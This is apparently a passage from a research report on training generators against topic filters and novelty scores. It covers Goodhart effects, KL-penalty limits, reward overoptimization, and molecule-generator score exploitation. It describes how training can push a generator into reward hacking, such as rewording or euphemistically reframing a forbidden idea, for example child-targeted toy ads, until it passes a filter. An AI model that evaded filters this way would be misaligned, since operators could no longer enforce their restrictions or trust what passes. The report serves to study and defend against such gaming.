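The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the best generator is π*. It multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r(x)/β) and rescales the results, as Gans also shows.

Suppose 98 percent of the original generator's ideas are permitted and get a reward of 1. Another 1.9 percent are forbidden and caught, and get 0. The remaining 0.1 percent are forbidden but accepted, and get 2 because they score as more novel. With β at 0.5, the weights are 0.98 × e² = 7.24 for permitted ideas, 0.019 for caught ideas and 0.001 × e⁴ = 0.055 for accepted forbidden ideas. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the shares in the table, which also includes results for other values of β.

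| β | Permitted | Forbidden and caught | Forbidden and accepted | Filter pass rate | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 98.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.71% | 0.27% | 99.3% | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 0.26% | 0.75% | 99.7% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 87% | 0.01% | 13% | 99.99% | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 4% | almost 0 | 96% | almost 100% | 6.4 |

The pass rate improves in every row, so an operator who watched only that number would think the training was going well. The total share of forbidden ideas falls at first, from 2 percent to about 0.9 percent when β is near 0.7, because the forbidden ideas that the filter catches disappear faster than the ones it accepts multiply. After that, the share climbs steeply.

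The growth comes entirely from the extra reward for novelty. If forbidden ideas that pass also earned a reward of 1, they would remain at about 0.1 percent of accepted ideas at every value of β, because training on the filter's verdicts would remove the ideas it catches without changing the proportions among the rest. The example holds the rewards fixed, whereas an archive that stores accepted ideas would gradually lower the novelty reward for forbidden ones.

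Gans proves a general version of this result for a reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature. As the penalty shrinks, the spurious feature can dominate what the generator produces. For a topic filter, that feature can be mild wording.

### Which lesson is easier to learn?

A generator can earn the same reward from a filter by rewording an idea as by leaving the topic. Suppose a user asks the charity's generator for a project on teenagers and soft drinks. The original generator proposes a plainly worded marketing plan 90 percent of the time, a permitted study 8 percent of the time and a reworded marketing plan 2 percent of the time. If the reward depends only on the filter's yes or no, hard training removes the plain marketing plans and leaves 80 percent permitted studies and 20 percent reworded plans. If reworded plans also earn an extra reward of 1 for novelty and β is 0.5,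 they make up about 65 percent of the ideas that pass.

The result therefore depends on what the generator already tends to write and on how much novelty each option keeps. Experiments suggest that existing tendencies matter. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure, with no penalty for diverging from the original model. The resulting models did as well on the new tasks as models trained on worked examples, but kept more of their earlier abilities. They also stayed closer to the original model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task.

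In a smaller test, a network saw pictures of digits and earned a reward for naming any digit that matched the picture in being odd or even, so 2, 4 and 8 were equally good answers to a picture of a 6. Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy while staying closer to the original network than training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition that the algorithm learns from outputs the model already produces fairly often, so each update stays near its current behaviour.

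"Near" here describes text the generator already produces fairly often. A reworded marketing plan is not near the generator's present behaviour if the generator rarely writes that way, even if the plan differs from a blocked one by only three words.

Language models often know how to reword an idea to pass the filter, since they have read about the same subjects in advertisements, textbooks and grant applications. Rewording also preserves everything else that earned a reward, including the idea's detail, novelty and relevance to the request. If the user asked how to sell more cola, a tap-water project might pass the filter but score badly for ignoring the question.

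Some evidence also suggests that training favours superficial changes, and replacing a conspicuous word is one such change. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, review work on shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a simple feature that happens to go with the right answer, such as a leafy background in pictures of insects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models, and models allowed to change less from the original, relied more on simple features such as length.

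But a pretrained model already represents topics. "Cola", "soft drink" and "carbonated beverage" appear in similar contexts in its training data, so an update that makes one cola-marketing plan less likely will probably make the others less likely too, including the reworded ones. The formula for π* doesn't account for this, because it assumes that training can adjust the probability of every output separately.

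In the example behind the table, 19 of every 20 forbidden ideas earn 0 and one earns 2. Their average reward is 0.1, while permitted ideas earn 1. If the learning algorithm treats the forbidden ideas as a group, it will push the generator away from the whole topic. To learn evasion instead, the generator needs enough examples of forbidden ideas that pass to learn that they are an exception. These examples become rarer as the generator moves away from the topic. If it writes a tenth as many forbidden ideas and their mix stays the same, the ones that pass fall from one in 1,000 ideas to one in 10,000, and a short training run may never produce any.

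For open requests, avoiding the topic is also a very small change. In the example, 98 percent of the generator's ideas are already permitted, and dropping the other 2 percent would move it only 0.02 nats from its original distribution. Earlier safety training may also have trained the generator to avoid some topics. For a large model, "don't propose ways to sell soft drinks" could be a simpler rule than a list of words that pass the filter.

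This argument is strong when requests are broad, training is short and the filter's mistakes are scattered. It is weaker if the filter consistently makes the same mistake. If "hydration products" always passes, the exception is easy to learn and every instance reinforces it. It is also weaker if users keep asking for the forbidden subject, because the generator then keeps producing examples of it. A generator could even learn to leave the topic first and later return to it in the wording that earns the highest reward.

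None of these experiments trained a generator against a topic filter, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs. The reward obtained in training doesn't show this either because, as Maier and colleagues stress, many different rules can fit the same training data and then give different results on new cases.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four versions of Goodhart's law, and which one applies depends on how the generator gets past the filter.

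A regressional effect occurs because a measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest values also tends to choose large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Similarly, the charity's lowest-scoring proposals will tend to be less acceptable than their scores suggest. An extremal effect occurs when optimization reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that understate wind speeds beyond their design limits. A filter that works well on ordinary proposals may similarly fail on vocabulary that was rare before training.

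Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal Goodhart effects, and the tail bounds for picking the most novel accepted idea describe how strong they can get. A causal Goodhart effect requires an intervention. In ordinary proposals, the project determines the wording, since a person who plans to market cola will usually write about cola. The filter depends on this connection, and a generator breaks it by changing the wording while keeping the project. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes grades without teaching the students anything.

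Their adversarial category covers agents whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary episode in colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Training on verdicts has the same structure. The operator rewards passing the filter, and training produces outputs that earn the reward without serving the operator's purpose. This can happen even if the generator doesn't understand the filter or intend to deceive anyone. A generator that reasons about what the filter detects would be a more clearly adversarial case, and written reasons for rejection would give it more information about the filter.

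### How far can optimization go before it does harm?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of how a proxy reward fails when a model is optimized against it. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from this gold model, then optimized a language model against each proxy, both by reinforcement learning and by taking the best of n answers. For a generator with a topic filter, the gold score would correspond to what the operator wants, and the proxy to the combined reward from the filter and the novelty score.

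The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best of n: R = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − γ log d).

The constants α and γ depend on the proxy and the method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The team fitted this curve to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

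Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A larger language model started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's. In these runs, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model diverged but didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, though the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

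Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-n selection to achieve similar gains, so the same number of nats doesn't mean the same optimization pressure under both methods. For best of n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the 6.4 nats in the last row of the table correspond to picking the best of about 1,700 ideas.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal effects. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the laws might break down for stronger models. The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs.

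The 2022 work didn't find a clean rule for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. A re-examination from September 2026 proposes one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, conclude that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the divergence allowed.

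If the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of m answers lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A divergence of K nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K answers. But M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so they give no information about which of the others are good. Once K exceeds about log M, the generator is choosing among answers that can't be ranked from the data.

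The team tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3 percent for the square root of M and 57.1 percent for M itself. Log M explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula.

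If the rule holds, doubling the filter's training data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence and raises the achievable gain by less than 3 percent, so it doesn't justify training the generator twice as hard. However, Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n selection and the exponential reweighting derived above, but didn't train the generator. Their comparisons also concerned general answer quality, so the rule may not carry over unchanged to a topic filter's yes-or-no labels.

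In both studies, the researchers could see the peak because they had a gold model. An operator who sees only the proxy can't tell when the peak has passed. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate this breaking point in advance, and call for a principled limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose systems.

### Why a divergence penalty may not be enough

A KL penalty works best when extreme rewards are very rare, which depends on the tail of the reward distribution. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so huge values remain possible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence from the original is arbitrarily close to zero.

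For instance, suppose one output in a trillion earns a reward of a million. A generator that learns to write such outputs once in every 100,000 attempts raises its average reward by about 10, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. Under an exponential tail, an output with that reward might have had a probability of about e^(−1,000,000), and the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats. If the huge rewards are errors, the generator with the heavy tail scores much higher on the proxy but is no more useful than before.

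Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. When they searched for constructed inputs with high rewards, the best would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 while adding over 13 nats of KL divergence. They also note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. A filter's yes-or-no verdict and a novelty score from 0 to 1 are both bounded. The danger is greater with a novelty score that has no upper limit, such as distance from earlier ideas.

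But light tails don't guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues' favourable theorem also assumes that the proxy's error is independent of true quality, which they acknowledge seems to fail in practice. The assumption fails for a topic filter because only forbidden ideas can be falsely accepted.

The effect of the error's tail can change when the error in a measure depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They assume that goal and error are independent and find that the tail of the error determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop that assumption. If goal and error are both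 normally distributed and the goal varies more, pushing the measure up still raises the goal, even as the two become less correlated. In another example, large errors occur mainly when the goal is low. Pushing the measure up then drives the goal towards its minimum, and the goal falls faster if the error has a lighter tail.

Even with a bounded reward, the penalty limits how far the generator moves but not in which direction. In the worked example, setting β = 0.5 raises the share of forbidden ideas that pass from 0.1 to 0.75 percent. This moves the generator 0.02 nats, about as far as giving up the forbidden topic altogether would.

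## How does a forbidden idea change its wording until it looks both permitted and new?

A generator can make a forbidden idea look permitted and new by changing its wording in small steps while the proposed work stays the same. This is called paraphrase drift. Euphemistic reframing goes further by giving the work a milder name, purpose or setting. A generator can also describe the work so abstractly that the text no longer mentions the forbidden part.

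Suppose a toy company uses a generator for marketing ideas and bars any idea for advertising to children. Its filter blocks proposals that score 0.5 or more, and its staff read only those with a novelty score of at least 0.6. An early idea is to show videos of a new building set to children aged 6 to 9 in a games app and count how many ask their parents for it. The table shows four rewordings of this idea, then an idea that actually changes the audience. The scores are invented for illustration.

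| Proposal | Filter score | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise our new building set to children with short videos in a games app | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Promote our latest construction kit to young players with short clips in a games app | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Share playful building stories with young fans in a games app | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Study how building stories in a games app encourage creativity in early learners | 0.30 | 0.62 |
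| Develop an interactive story layer that deepens early engagement with construction | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Advertise our new building set to grandparents with short videos in a news app | 0.58 | 0.27 |

The "construction kit" version only swaps words for near-synonyms. The company would still make the same videos, show them to the same children and count the requests. Small changes like this add up. Two embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If every rewrite has a similarity of 0.9 to the one before, and each moves the embedding in an unrelated direction, the fifth rewrite has a similarity of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, to the original.

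The "young fans" version describes the advertising as storytelling, but the videos are the same and the company would still count how many children ask for the set. The "early learners" version also changes the stated purpose, so the project looks like educational research. The company might add a creativity questionnaire, but the children would still watch the videos and staff would count the requests.

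The "story layer" version mentions no product, children or app, and could equally describe a museum exhibit for architecture students. But if the budget and schedule carry over from the first version, the company will still run the videos. Unlike the other rewordings, which describe the forbidden work misleadingly, this one omits it, so the filter and the novelty check have little to match.

The grandparents idea is permitted, but it fails on both scores because its wording is so close to the original. A generator that keeps the best-scoring version would end up with the story layer.

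### Why one rewording can improve both scores

Many filters and novelty checks compare a proposal's text with other texts. Suppose the filter score is the proposal's similarity to the closest forbidden example, and the novelty score is one minus its similarity to the closest known idea. If the same text, say an old campaign for toy cars, is closest in both cases, then

novelty score = 1 − filter score.

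A rewording that lowers the filter score by 0.2 then raises the novelty score by 0.2, whether or not the work has changed.

The scores can also change independently. "Creativity in early learners" is a stock phrase in education, so a novelty check that searches education papers might find many close matches and rate the fourth version as less novel than the third. If an archive holds only accepted ideas, the forbidden idea may look new before anyone rewords it. How much a rewording raises the novelty score therefore depends on how the score works, and on which texts the idea comes to resemble as well as which it stops resembling.

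Embedding distance is a common measure of novelty. *MindFlow* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, calculates novelty as one minus the average cosine similarity to a set of existing texts. It scores an idea's motivation and method separately, then averages the two. If both start at 0.3 and a new stated purpose raises the motivation's score to 0.7, the overall score rises to 0.5 with no change in the method.

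*LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, gives more weight to the closest paper. It computes

similarity = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity,

and converts a high result into a low novelty score. Suppose a search returns ten papers, one of which the idea copies exactly, while the other nine each have a similarity of 0.5. A rewording then reduces the similarity to the copied paper from 1 to 0.7. One minus the average barely changes, from 0.45 to 0.48, so that score hardly notices the copy in the first place. LigBench's combined similarity drops from 0.82 to 0.63. Its formula is better at exposing a copy, but it also rewards the rewording more.

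The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) lists reliance on surface-level meaning as a weakness of computed scores. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) found that when a paper is scored for novelty against work from a distant field, the distance to the nearest paper increases in practically every case. An old idea can therefore look new if a new setting leads the search to the wrong field.

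Embeddings withstand plain paraphrase fairly well. Liu and Zhai took 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research and scored each paper's novelty by its embedding distance to the nearest earlier paper in its area. They then added a copy or a paraphrase of the paper to the earlier work and checked whether the score fell. It fell for every copy and for 99 percent of the paraphrases, but only 66 percent of the time when they instead scattered paraphrases of a quarter of the paper's claims across different earlier papers.

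The score did worse on real disputes. In 197 cases where a conference reviewer had named earlier work that undercut a paper's novelty, adding that work lowered the score only 25 percent of the time. The score depends only on the closest text, and the named work was typically the eighth-closest. These tests also measure only whether the score moves in the right direction, so a paraphrase could pass them and still look much newer than an exact copy.

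In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), a language model polished the wording of 300 solutions to mathematics problems while keeping every step of the reasoning. The reworded solutions had an average similarity of 0.834 to their originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem. Measured as one minus similarity, rewording alone produced about half as much distance as a different solution did (0.166 compared with 0.319). The paper concludes that its novelty signal follows the reasoning and not the surface form, but a generator rewarded for distance could still benefit from rewording. Style can matter more when the writer changes. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) avoids comparing the embeddings of texts from different model families because the choice of model usually dominates the differences.

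**N-gram novelty** is the share of a text's short word sequences that don't occur in a reference text. "Advertise building sets to children" and "promote construction kits to youngsters" have no two-word sequence in common, so the second phrase scores as completely novel when compared with the first. N-gram scores work well for finding copied text but poorly for detecting the same idea in different words.

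**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

If four words each have a probability of one in ten, their combined perplexity is 10. If a generator replaces one of them with a word whose probability is one in 1,000, and the other probabilities don't change, the perplexity rises to about 32. Perplexity alone therefore can't be used to tell an unusual idea from an ordinary one with an unusual word in it.

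**Model judges** read an idea, sometimes together with related papers, and rate its novelty. They can in principle look past the wording, but their ratings may reflect something other than novelty. Liu and Zhai tested RAG-Novelty, a judge that receives information about related papers. When they added an exact copy of a paper to the earlier work, the paper's novelty rating fell only 28 percent of the time. The ratings did track which papers a conference had accepted, even when the researchers replaced the information about related work with that of a random other paper, so the ratings apparently reflected how good the paper looked.

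Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared all four kinds of score with the views of working scientists. They had language models propose hypotheses based on the puzzles in recent preprints, then asked the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses, which produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings. On 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, each kind of score identified the one the scientist had rated more novel about half the time, as would be expected by chance. Model judges that compared the two hypotheses directly did a little better, at 53 to 61 percent.

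Two model judges also rated hypotheses written by language models as more novel than the scientists' own. On a nine-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses 7.30 and the scientists' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues warn that an idea may sound original because its phrasing is unfamiliar. They also point out that the simpler scores measure something different from what the scientists rated, which explains part of the disagreement.

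### Generators that reword on purpose

Some systems reword ideas as part of their search for novelty. In SciMON, one of the systems that Liu and colleagues survey, a language model rewrites an idea until its similarity to earlier ideas falls below a threshold. A real change to the idea would lower the similarity enough, but a thorough paraphrase might too.

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Gap Detection*, look for directions in embedding space that are relevant to a request but far from the nearest existing answer. Their system turns each direction into a few concept words and prompts a language model to write a sentence about them, avoiding 12 words common in the existing answers and using different sentence patterns. On 90 open-ended questions, this reduced the average similarity between answers by 10.8 percent. The team checks separately whether an answer suits the task, because distance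 from other answers doesn't establish that.

Neither system has a topic filter. If the toy company added one to a system like Gap Detection and stored the blocked ideas among the existing answers, "advertise" and "children" could end up on the list of words to avoid. Storing blocked ideas stops them from looking new, but here it would also steer the generator away from the words the filter relies on.

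### How well do novelty checks recognize old work in new words?

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested novelty checks on papers reworded at four levels of disguise. The lightest turned "we did" into "we will", and the second paraphrased the whole text. The third gave the work a different motivation and left its method unnamed. The heaviest started from a different theoretical or practical problem and replaced specific numbers with general statements. For the third and fourth levels, a model confirmed that the reworded papers still solved the same core problem with the same core mechanism.

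A check that compares keywords and titles caught 90 of 100 proposals at the lightest level and none at the other three. Checks that use a language model did much better. CoI-Agent's caught all 100 at the lightest level and 93 at the heaviest, while ClaimNov, the team's own claim-by-claim check, caught 99 and 92.

These figures come from an easy search through at most 20 earlier papers. The team repeated the test on 40 of the papers, this time searching about 200 earlier ones. ClaimNov still caught all 40 at the lightest level of disguise, but at the heaviest it caught 28, down from 35. The same language model wrote the disguises and judged them, which could have affected the results in either direction.

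The team also measured false alarms on 400 generated ideas that seemed new at the time and that researchers later carried out at least in part. The check by Si and colleagues rejected 96 percent of these, CoI-Agent's check rejected 3.8 percent, and ClaimNov rejected 1.5 percent. But some of the 400 were probably not new. People examined 45 of them and judged that 17 had already been done in earlier papers.

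For their own tests of model judges in October 2026, Sternlicht and colleagues took the more novel ideas from highly rated submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The less novel ones were poorly rated submissions and ideas that a language model had produced in a single attempt. The team had no reviews of the generated ideas and assumed they were less novel. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources and agreed with the team on all of them, including 25 that the strongest model judge had got wrong.

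When the team rewrote each abstract as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, the score for judging single ideas fell by up to 8 points for some judges and hardly changed for others. Changing the wording of the question had a much larger effect. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. When the prompt didn't mention reviewers, GPT-5.4 gave a different verdict on 55.8 percent of the pairs that included a generated idea.

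Looking up related papers could also mislead a judge. In one case, a judge working from memory correctly dismissed an idea as "a broad composition of known components". After receiving five related abstracts, it called the idea novel relative to them. A topic filter built on a language model may be just as sensitive to presentation, but the study didn't test one.

### Generated proposals that restate existing work

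In those tests, researchers either wrote the disguises deliberately or didn't look for any. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked for disguises in the ordinary output of idea generators. They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to assume plagiarism and search for the sources. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals and 14 were examples that earlier projects had published as showcases. Experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers part by part.

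Seven documents received a score of 5 and five received a 4, which means that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed all 12 cases, which make up 24 percent of the documents. Including cases where those researchers couldn't be reached raises the share to 36 percent. One showcase proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper had called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of its method matched that paper too. Reviewers in the original project hadn't noticed the overlap.

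The instruction to presume plagiarism may have raised scores, and in four cases the source's authors lowered a score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. They didn't examine any human-written proposals, so it isn't clear whether 24 percent is unusually high.

Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Language models given both a proposal and its source recognized the match about 89 percent of the time. When the models had to find the source using a search engine for papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51 percent of the time and GPT-4o 69 percent. The plagiarism service Turnitin and the research assistant OpenScholar found none of the sources for a sample of 36 proposals. The new wording mainly made the sources harder to find.

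That is somewhat encouraging for topic filters, because a filter doesn't need to search for the restriction it enforces. But a source paper describes one method in detail, whereas "no advertising to children" is a general rule. Matching a vague proposal to a general rule may be harder than matching two descriptions of the same method.

### Euphemisms and words that get past moderators

People also rename things without changing them. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker called one form of this the "euphemism treadmill", in which a polite new word takes on the associations of the thing it names and speakers then look for another. "Moron" was a clinical term in the early twentieth century before it became an insult. "Mentally retarded" later served as a more neutral term until it became an insult too. In 2010 the United States replaced "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in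 federal law.

Moderation on social media speeds up the creation of new vocabulary. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some TikTok users wrote "panini" for "pandemic" because they believed TikTok was hiding videos that used the real word. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014, when Instagram blocked searches for several tags that promoted eating disorders. Users switched to altered spellings, which became more elaborate over time. The groups using the new spellings were more active than those using the originals, and their posts contained more harmful material.

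These users knew what they were avoiding and chose their words accordingly. A generator can produce the same pattern without any intention. Suppose a program replaces words with random synonyms, and the toy company keeps the version with the lowest filter score out of every 20. The wording will become milder each round, even though the program has no information about the filter or the restriction. Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the language model in their "resonance graph" example may have learned to disguise existing work. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a model asked for novel proposals could also rename familiar methods out of habit. The pipeline's own plagiarism check removed only about 1 percent of proposals, so it can't have selected strongly for disguise.

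A human code word has to make sense to its intended audience, while a generator's wording only has to score well, so it can become too vague for anyone to understand. A euphemism also stops hiding its meaning once enough listeners learn it, but a phrase that passes a fixed filter will keep passing until someone updates the filter.

### Would the same work be done?

Two versions of an idea have the same subject and differ only in description if people carrying them out would do the same work and get the same result. For the toy company, the relevant facts are who would watch the videos, what the videos would show and what staff would measure.

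By this test, the second and third versions in the table are the original idea reworded. So is the "early learners" version, apart from its questionnaire. The grandparents idea uses much the same videos, but it differs on the point the restriction covers, because children don't see them. The test can't be applied to the "story layer" until the generator supplies a concrete plan.

The work can change while the result stays the same. If the company paid popular video hosts to play with the building set in front of their young viewers, staff would do different work, but the result would still be advertising to children. The idea would be new but still forbidden. The comparison shows whether the idea has changed, but someone still has to judge the work against the restriction.

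Novelty researchers use similar questions, but a new purpose alone can be enough for them. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) counts an idea as novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from all the earlier papers retrieved for comparison. A new combination of these or a new area of application also counts. The "early learners" version could therefore be novel just because of its stated purpose. This definition is reasonable for research, where using a known method for a new purpose can be a contribution, but it is a poor guide to whether a forbidden project has changed.

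Novelty checks also accept ideas that partly overlap with existing work. Liu and colleagues inserted one existing contribution into each of 100 new ideas, and ClaimNov correctly accepted 91 of the results. A topic filter with the same tolerance would accept a mostly harmless proposal that included one forbidden experiment.

People can find such comparisons difficult. In a study by Shahid and colleagues, two of the researchers rated the novelty of 51 ideas. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.68 when they used only two categories and considered only the papers provided. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one of them had overlooked details in a paper. Whether two texts describe the same work is a narrower question than novelty, but answering it still requires close reading.

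A filter can also block a proposal because it was badly worded. Suppose the toy company's designers propose to "watch children play with our building set and find out what makes them want it", and the filter blocks this with a score of 0.81. They change it to "play-test the building set with 20 children to find pieces that are hard to join", which scores 0.34. The designers always meant to look for awkward pieces, so the work and the result are the same in both versions. The rewording is still legitimate, because the work was never advertising and the new text describes it more accurately.

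The case becomes doubtful if staff also plan to note which colours and slogans make the children ask for the set, so that the company can print them on the box. The play-test would then help the company advertise to children, and the new description would omit this. The company could approve the search for awkward pieces but forbid staff to record anything about slogans or packaging.

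## What happened when molecule generators were optimized against scores and exclusion rules?

Molecule generators optimized for one score often produce molecules that do badly on others, although researchers disagree about how far the generators are exploiting the score. For years, drug designers have rewarded generators for predicted properties and novelty, and screened the output for unwanted substructures. They can also check the results in a way the toy company can't, because a molecule has a definite structure whatever it is called, and chemists can make it and measure what it does.

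In goal-directed generation, a program proposes structures, a scoring function rates them, and the program favours structures like the best ones. The ratings usually come from models trained on laboratory measurements to predict a property, such as whether a molecule acts on a certain protein. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a 2025 review, notes the risk that a generator will exploit accidental features of the scoring function.

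### Structural alerts and where to put them

A structural alert is a pattern of atoms and bonds that medicinal chemists distrust, for example because molecules that contain it tend to be unstable or give misleading test results. Software flags any molecule that contains the pattern. *HEDGEHOG* (Ryabchenko, Gurevich and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for molecule generators, draws on 2,458 structural alerts from 23 sets of rules.

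Alerts often flag good molecules. When Ryabchenko and colleagues ran 673 approved oral drugs through their standard settings, 486 met the limits on size and other basic properties. The alerts and related structural checks then blocked 118 of these, or 24 percent. If approval is a fair sign of quality, those 118 are false rejections. The team warns that no collection of alerts works as universal exclusion rules.

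An alert can also miss a bad molecule, because it only matches patterns that someone has written down. A classifier trained on examples might recognize similar faults in unlisted structures. But Palmacci, Nahal and colleagues report in *E-GuARD* that scarce data limit the accuracy of models that predict which molecules will interfere with laboratory tests.

A designer can apply alerts and other filters after generation, which chemists call post-hoc filtering, or build them into the score used to optimize the generator. With a language model, the designer can also state the rules in the prompt. *MolecureAI*, a drug-discovery platform, gives its model a list of things to avoid in each round.

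Language models don't always learn such rules from their failures. In the drug-design tasks of *SMDD-Bench* (2026), models kept testing variants of the same structures after their molecules broke a constraint, instead of working out which feature caused the failure. The benchmark treats this as wasted effort, and it isn't evidence of evasion. But a generator that keeps trying close variants of blocked molecules could come across a gap in the filter without learning anything about the rule.

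### Classifiers held back from the generator

*On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether generators were improving molecules or only raising their scores. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) repeated the experiment and disputed the first paper's interpretation.

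Renz and colleagues used three datasets of molecules, each labelled as active or inactive against a different protein. They split each dataset in half and trained three classifiers. Each was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and its score was the share of trees that voted "active". The first classifier was trained on one half, and its score was the generator's reward. The other two were controls, whose scores the generator never received. One was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the other was trained on the remaining half. All three were about equally accurate, so chemists would normally have treated them as interchangeable.

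Three generators then searched for high-scoring molecules. One produced molecules by mutation and recombination, one was a neural network that repeatedly trained on its own best output, and one moved a swarm of search points through a numerical map of molecules. The reward score climbed, while the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the reward classifier, some caused by its random seed and others by its training data. The generated molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second.

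Langevin and colleagues objected that nobody had checked whether the classifiers agreed about ordinary molecules. They set aside 10 percent of each dataset before training and added close chemical variants to make this sample ten times larger. No generator had optimized these molecules. Yet for those with the highest reward scores, the reward score differed by about 0.3 on average from the score given by the control classifier, which was trained on the other half of the data. For the protein EGFR, the molecules with the highest reward scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the control classifier. A generator could therefore produce a large gap between the two scores just by finding ordinary molecules with high reward scores.

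The team then estimated what control scores to expect during optimization. For each generated molecule, they drew control scores from ordinary molecules with similar reward scores and calculated the range containing 95 percent of the draws. The control scores in the experiment didn't fall below this range. For two of the three proteins, high-scoring ordinary molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second.

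On this account, the gap is largely a regressional Goodhart effect, in which selecting molecules for high scores also selects for large prediction errors. The errors were large because the datasets were small and noisy. The EGFR dataset, for example, had 842 molecules, only 40 of them active. The chosen molecules are worse than their scores suggest under either explanation, but if the predictor's errors are the cause, collecting better data will help more than restraining the generator.

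Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed about ordinary molecules. In one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. In the other, they used more decision trees and stopped the trees from making rules for just one or two molecules. On both tasks, the generators produced no major gap between reward and control scores.

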